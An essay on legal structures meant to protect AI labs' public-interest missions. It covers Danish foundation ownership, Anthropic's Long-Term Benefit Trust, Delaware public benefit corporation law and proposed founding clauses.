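Denmark has about 1,300 foundations that own businesses. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk's capital but about 77% of the votes, because its shares carry more votes. Novo Nordisk can therefore sell shares to outsiders without the foundation losing control. A Danish foundation's board also needs a public authority's approval to change the foundation's purpose.

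#### What studies of these companies found

In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), the economist Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish foundation-owned companies borrowed less than others, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Roughly 60% of them last 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies. Part of that gap probably comes from selection, since founders tend to hand over to foundations companies that are already doing well. In a 2004 study, Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than the rest.

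Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied 121 companies owned by 113 Danish foundations between 2003 and 2008. The companies earned better returns where the foundation kept more distance from their management, for instance by having fewer people serve on both boards. OpenAI is close to the opposite extreme, since its two boards are nearly identical.

These studies measured financial returns and survival, not service to the public. Many Danish foundations exist partly to keep their company going, so its survival counts as success for them. A charity for safe AI might have to shrink its company or even close it, and we can learn very little from the Danish record about whether it would.

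Most of these companies also paid for their growth out of profits over many decades. When they needed a lot of outside money, the rules had to be loosened. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter required it to own a majority of the brewer's shares until 2007, when the foundation changed the charter so that Carlsberg could raise money for a large takeover. The foundation kept a majority of the votes.

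#### When investors object

In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors announced they would leave because the Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted to change the board faster and further than they did. The next month the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chair of the company, and other investors didn't have the votes to stop him.

That dispute was about business performance, but it shows that a foundation can replace a board against the board's wishes. OpenAI's charity had similar legal power in 2023 but lost, probably because OpenAI's staff could have carried on much as before at Microsoft. If Novo Nordisk's scientists had walked out, its factories and patents would have stayed.

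#### Copying the form in the United States

An American founder can't just copy Novo Nordisk's structure, because a private foundation generally can't hold more than 20% of a company's voting stock. Since 2018 an exception has let a private foundation own a company outright if, among other things, all the profits go to charity. This suits Newman's Own, which makes salad dressing, but not a frontier lab, which needs outside investors. The lab's charity would therefore have to qualify as a public charity, as OpenAI's does.

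Ebrahim, the management professor who noticed the missing word "safely", suggested two American models in The Conversation. The Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit, owns The Philadelphia Inquirer, which became a PBC in 2016. When the health insurer Health Net became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a health foundation. That is about three times the share the OpenAI Foundation received. But neither a newspaper nor an insurer needs nearly as much capital as a frontier lab, and a charity that started with 80% of a lab would soon own much less as the lab issued new shares.

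### A PBC with a purpose trust

Anthropic's founders wanted investors' money without letting investors choose most of the board. The lawyers who designed their solution, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explained how the Trust appoints directors:

1. Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, and gave it to the Trust. It carries hardly any claim on profits.
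2. The stock lets the trustees elect some of the company's directors. They began with one of five and were due to gain a majority as time passed and the company raised more money.
3. The company chose the first five trustees, who have no financial stake in it. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, after consulting the company.

Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees became a majority of its board when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. The Trust now elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

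The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If the Trust's four directors refused to dismiss the chief executive, the trustees could replace them with four who were willing, and those four could outvote the other three directors. No public evidence suggests that the trustees have ever tried anything like this.

#### Who can change the Trust

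Under the 2023 design, the trustees and the stockholders could amend the arrangement together. The trustees and the directors could also amend it, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the stockholders' power as a "failsafe", because the Trust was an experiment and might go wrong. The supermajority needed to use this power grows as the Trust becomes more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the concern that stockholders could use it to overrule or abolish the Trust. How serious this risk is depends on who holds the votes.

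Anthropic's seven co-founders have held most of its shares since it listed them in November 2026. They jointly hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, and each founder who stays has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Public shareholders therefore can't outvote them. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees have their own class of shares, which carries votes only on special matters and is allocated almost entirely by how much stock each employee has pledged to charity.

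These rules protect the mission from outside investors much better than from Anthropic's own executives and staff. In 2023, OpenAI's executives and staff defeated its board by threatening to leave. If thezvi is right, their counterparts at Anthropic could also win by voting. But employees who have pledged a lot to charity may care more about the mission than ordinary shareholders do.

The founders' share will eventually lapse as they leave, and the Trust will then matter more. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will from that point divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow any hostile takeover.

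#### Who can sue the trustees

Delaware's law on purpose trusts lets the trust agreement name its enforcers. Anthropic's agreement names the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. So if the trustees neglected the mission, the company they supervise and its investors would have the clearest right to challenge them. A member of the public couldn't sue, and since this isn't a charitable trust, an attorney general probably couldn't rely on charity law either.

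The Trust therefore depends on its trustees. One of the first five was Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. More recent appointees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. thezvi complains that the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Anthropic quotes the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, defending Cuéllar's appointment because the trustees need to understand geopolitics.

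#### What it cost in capital

The Trust doesn't seem to have deterred investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering and another $26 billion from companies including Nvidia and Microsoft, at a valuation of about $1.1 trillion based on shares outstanding. The Tech Portal called the offering the largest on record. Investors may have accepted the Trust because they expect it to have little effect on the business. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it didn't expect the Trust to interfere in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Investors might be more wary of a trust that had recently blocked a profitable model.

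### A PBC on its own

A PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate. The Delaware Code doesn't give any of these priority. Under the Code, directors also owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, so those people can't sue.

#### The right to sue

Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue over the balance. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

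For a large lab, the two thresholds are far apart. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares are worth $2 million, which many funds and quite a few individuals could afford. OpenAI Group isn't listed, so its shareholders need the full 2%, a stake worth about $25 billion at its valuation of $1.25 trillion. In *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, Whitmer of Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI's move to a PBC would shift enforcement from public servants to "self interested shareholders".

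Directors who are sued can rely on a safe harbour, which treats a director's balancing decision as proper if the director was informed, had no conflict of interest, and didn't do something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock isn't by itself a conflict. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests hasn't acted in bad faith or disloyally, so shareholders will rarely get damages.

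#### The record in court

In 2025, legal scholars knew of no successful case against a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) for neglecting its mission, and a 2026 ruling suggests that winning one would be hard.

MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, urgently needed cash in January 2025. Two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that would raise their combined holding from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. They would convert what the company owed them into shares at $2.25 each, down from the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Holders of more than half the stock wrote to the board to object and ask for a shareholder vote. The board never held one, and a committee of three independent directors approved the deal.

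In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock in a public benefit corporation (PBC) sued. Cook, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, dismissed their case in July 2026. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that a PBC's directors have no such duty, because they must also consider interests other than the shareholders'. He left open whether courts should still look more closely than usual at how a PBC's board balances all these interests when it sells control.

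The plaintiffs lost because their complaint alleged only that the committee didn't search hard enough for a better deal. They argued in a later brief that it had done no balancing at all, but they gave no facts to support this. Cook noted that they hadn't used their right as stockholders to inspect the company's records before suing.

Commentators disagree about how novel the ruling is. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) describes it in its title as the court's first on such companies. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026) more safely calls it only the court's first on the balancing test in a change of control.

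The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* wanted more money, not more public benefit, so nobody yet knows how a Delaware court would treat shareholders who accused a lab of recklessness, though they would face the same safe harbour. But the ruling helps boards that want to put safety first. They can reject the highest bid for their lab if they judge that a lower bidder would run it more safely, and shareholders will struggle to challenge that decision.

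#### How xAI stopped being one

A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) can normally give up that status if its board and the holders of a majority of its stock vote to do so. Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a PBC is "a clear and durable vehicle" for companies with aims beyond profit, but it is durable only if the owners want it to be.

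Elon Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, state law required xAI to have an outsider assess its effect on society and the environment each year, and to publish a report. xAI gave up that status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. At the time, Musk was fighting OpenAI in court over OpenAI's public purpose. CNBC first reported the change the following year.

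### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

DeepMind, a London lab, tried to get a protected purpose after it had sold itself. When Google bought it in 2014, Google promised the founders an ethics board but never published its members' names. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that they had considered the kind of legal structure nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Google turned them down, and the talks ended that spring.

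By then DeepMind had very little to bargain with. Google owned all of it, paid for its research, and in 2019 had written off £1.1 billion of its debt. The founders could have resigned, but the computers and the models would have stayed with Google. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain.

A founder's bargaining position is strongest before the first large investment. Investors can still decline to invest at that point, but they can't claim that anyone changed the terms after they committed.

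### Clauses to write at the start

#### A specific purpose

Anthropic's stated purpose, to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", is hardly easier to enforce than OpenAI's. A founder could keep a broad aim like this and add rules a judge can check. For example, the certificate of incorporation could forbid the lab to release a model until a tester with no financial interest in the lab has published an assessment of whether the model can help people build biological weapons or can evade its developers' control.

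The certificate should also make these rules hard to remove. It could require a two-thirds vote and an outside charity's consent before the company changes its purpose or gives up PBC status.

This arrangement makes the lab less flexible. A list of dangers written today will look dated in ten years, and the lab may have to hold back a harmless product because its tester is slow. Letting the outside charity approve updates reduces this problem but also gives the charity a lot of power.

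#### A named outside enforcer

A contract could give a university or an independent nonprofit with no lab of its own the right to see safety records, be told about planned changes and sue. If the lab is a charity, a large donor can write these rights into the gift agreement. If it is a PBC, the university or nonprofit can sign a contract with the company. The 2% rule applies to lawsuits over the directors' balancing duty, so it probably wouldn't block a breach-of-contract claim.

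The contract can also allow more time to sue over breaches that develop slowly. Delaware lets the parties to a written contract worth at least $100,000 agree on a time limit for lawsuits of up to 20 years, instead of the usual three.

Investors will pay less for shares in a company that an outside enforcer can take to court. The discount should be smaller if the enforcer can seek court orders but not damages. The enforcer may also lose interest or come to depend on the lab's goodwill, so the contract should name a successor.

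The Delaware Code also lets founders of a PBC strengthen shareholders' lawsuits by stating in the certificate that failing to balance the interests counts as disloyalty or bad faith. That would expose directors to personal liability, so the lab would pay more for their insurance and some good candidates would refuse to serve.

#### Separate boards

If a charity or trust controls the company, most of its directors or trustees should not sit on the company's board, work for the company or own its shares. Hansmann and Thomsen's results suggest that this separation needn't hurt the business. But outsiders know less and take longer to decide, which can be harmful during a funding round or an emergency. These outsiders need the right to attend the company's meetings and to question its engineers directly. The lab must also find more people who understand AI and don't already work for a competitor.

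#### An independent budget

Overseers who must ask the company for money are unlikely to hire an expert the company dislikes. The founding documents could give the overseers a fixed share of the company's revenue. A 0.1% share of the $33.24 billion Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026 would have been about $33 million, slightly more than LawZero had when it launched.

Money is scarcest when a lab is young, so the payments could start only once revenue passes a certain level. A cash endowment would be safer for the overseers but harder for a new lab to afford. Shares cost nothing at first, but they give the overseers a financial reason not to halt a model.

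#### Conditions that trigger a review

To catch a slow breach like the one Musk alleged, a founder can decide in advance which events require an independent review, such as:

- outside investors coming to own more than half of the company;
- any change to a limit on investors' profits;
- the closure of a safety team;
- the escape of an AI system from a test environment.

The board would have to give the enforcer its written reasons within, say, 30 days, and changes to the lab's structure would have to wait another 60 days. The lab could lose a funding round because of that delay if investors have a better offer elsewhere. Having too many triggers for review would also make the reviews a formality, so it's better to have only a few important ones.

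#### A plan for a walkout

None of these clauses helps if the staff can all leave to work for an investor. The lab could ask each large investor to promise not to hire the lab's employees for a year after a dispute over control. Some investors would refuse, and a court might not enforce the promise, because it restricts where people can work. The lab could also arrange for staff share sales to go ahead even if the board dismisses the chief executive. Buyers would probably want a lower price, but employees would have less financial reason to oppose the board.

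### What a legislature could add

Private documents can't give an attorney general new powers, but a state legislature could let its attorney general enforce a PBC's balancing duty, so the public wouldn't have to rely on shareholders to do it. This would have drawbacks for the state as well as its companies, because a lab that disliked the rule could incorporate elsewhere.

It would be much less burdensome to require a lab to announce publicly, some months in advance, that it plans to give up PBC status. Such a rule in Nevada would have given the public a chance to object before xAI gave up that status.
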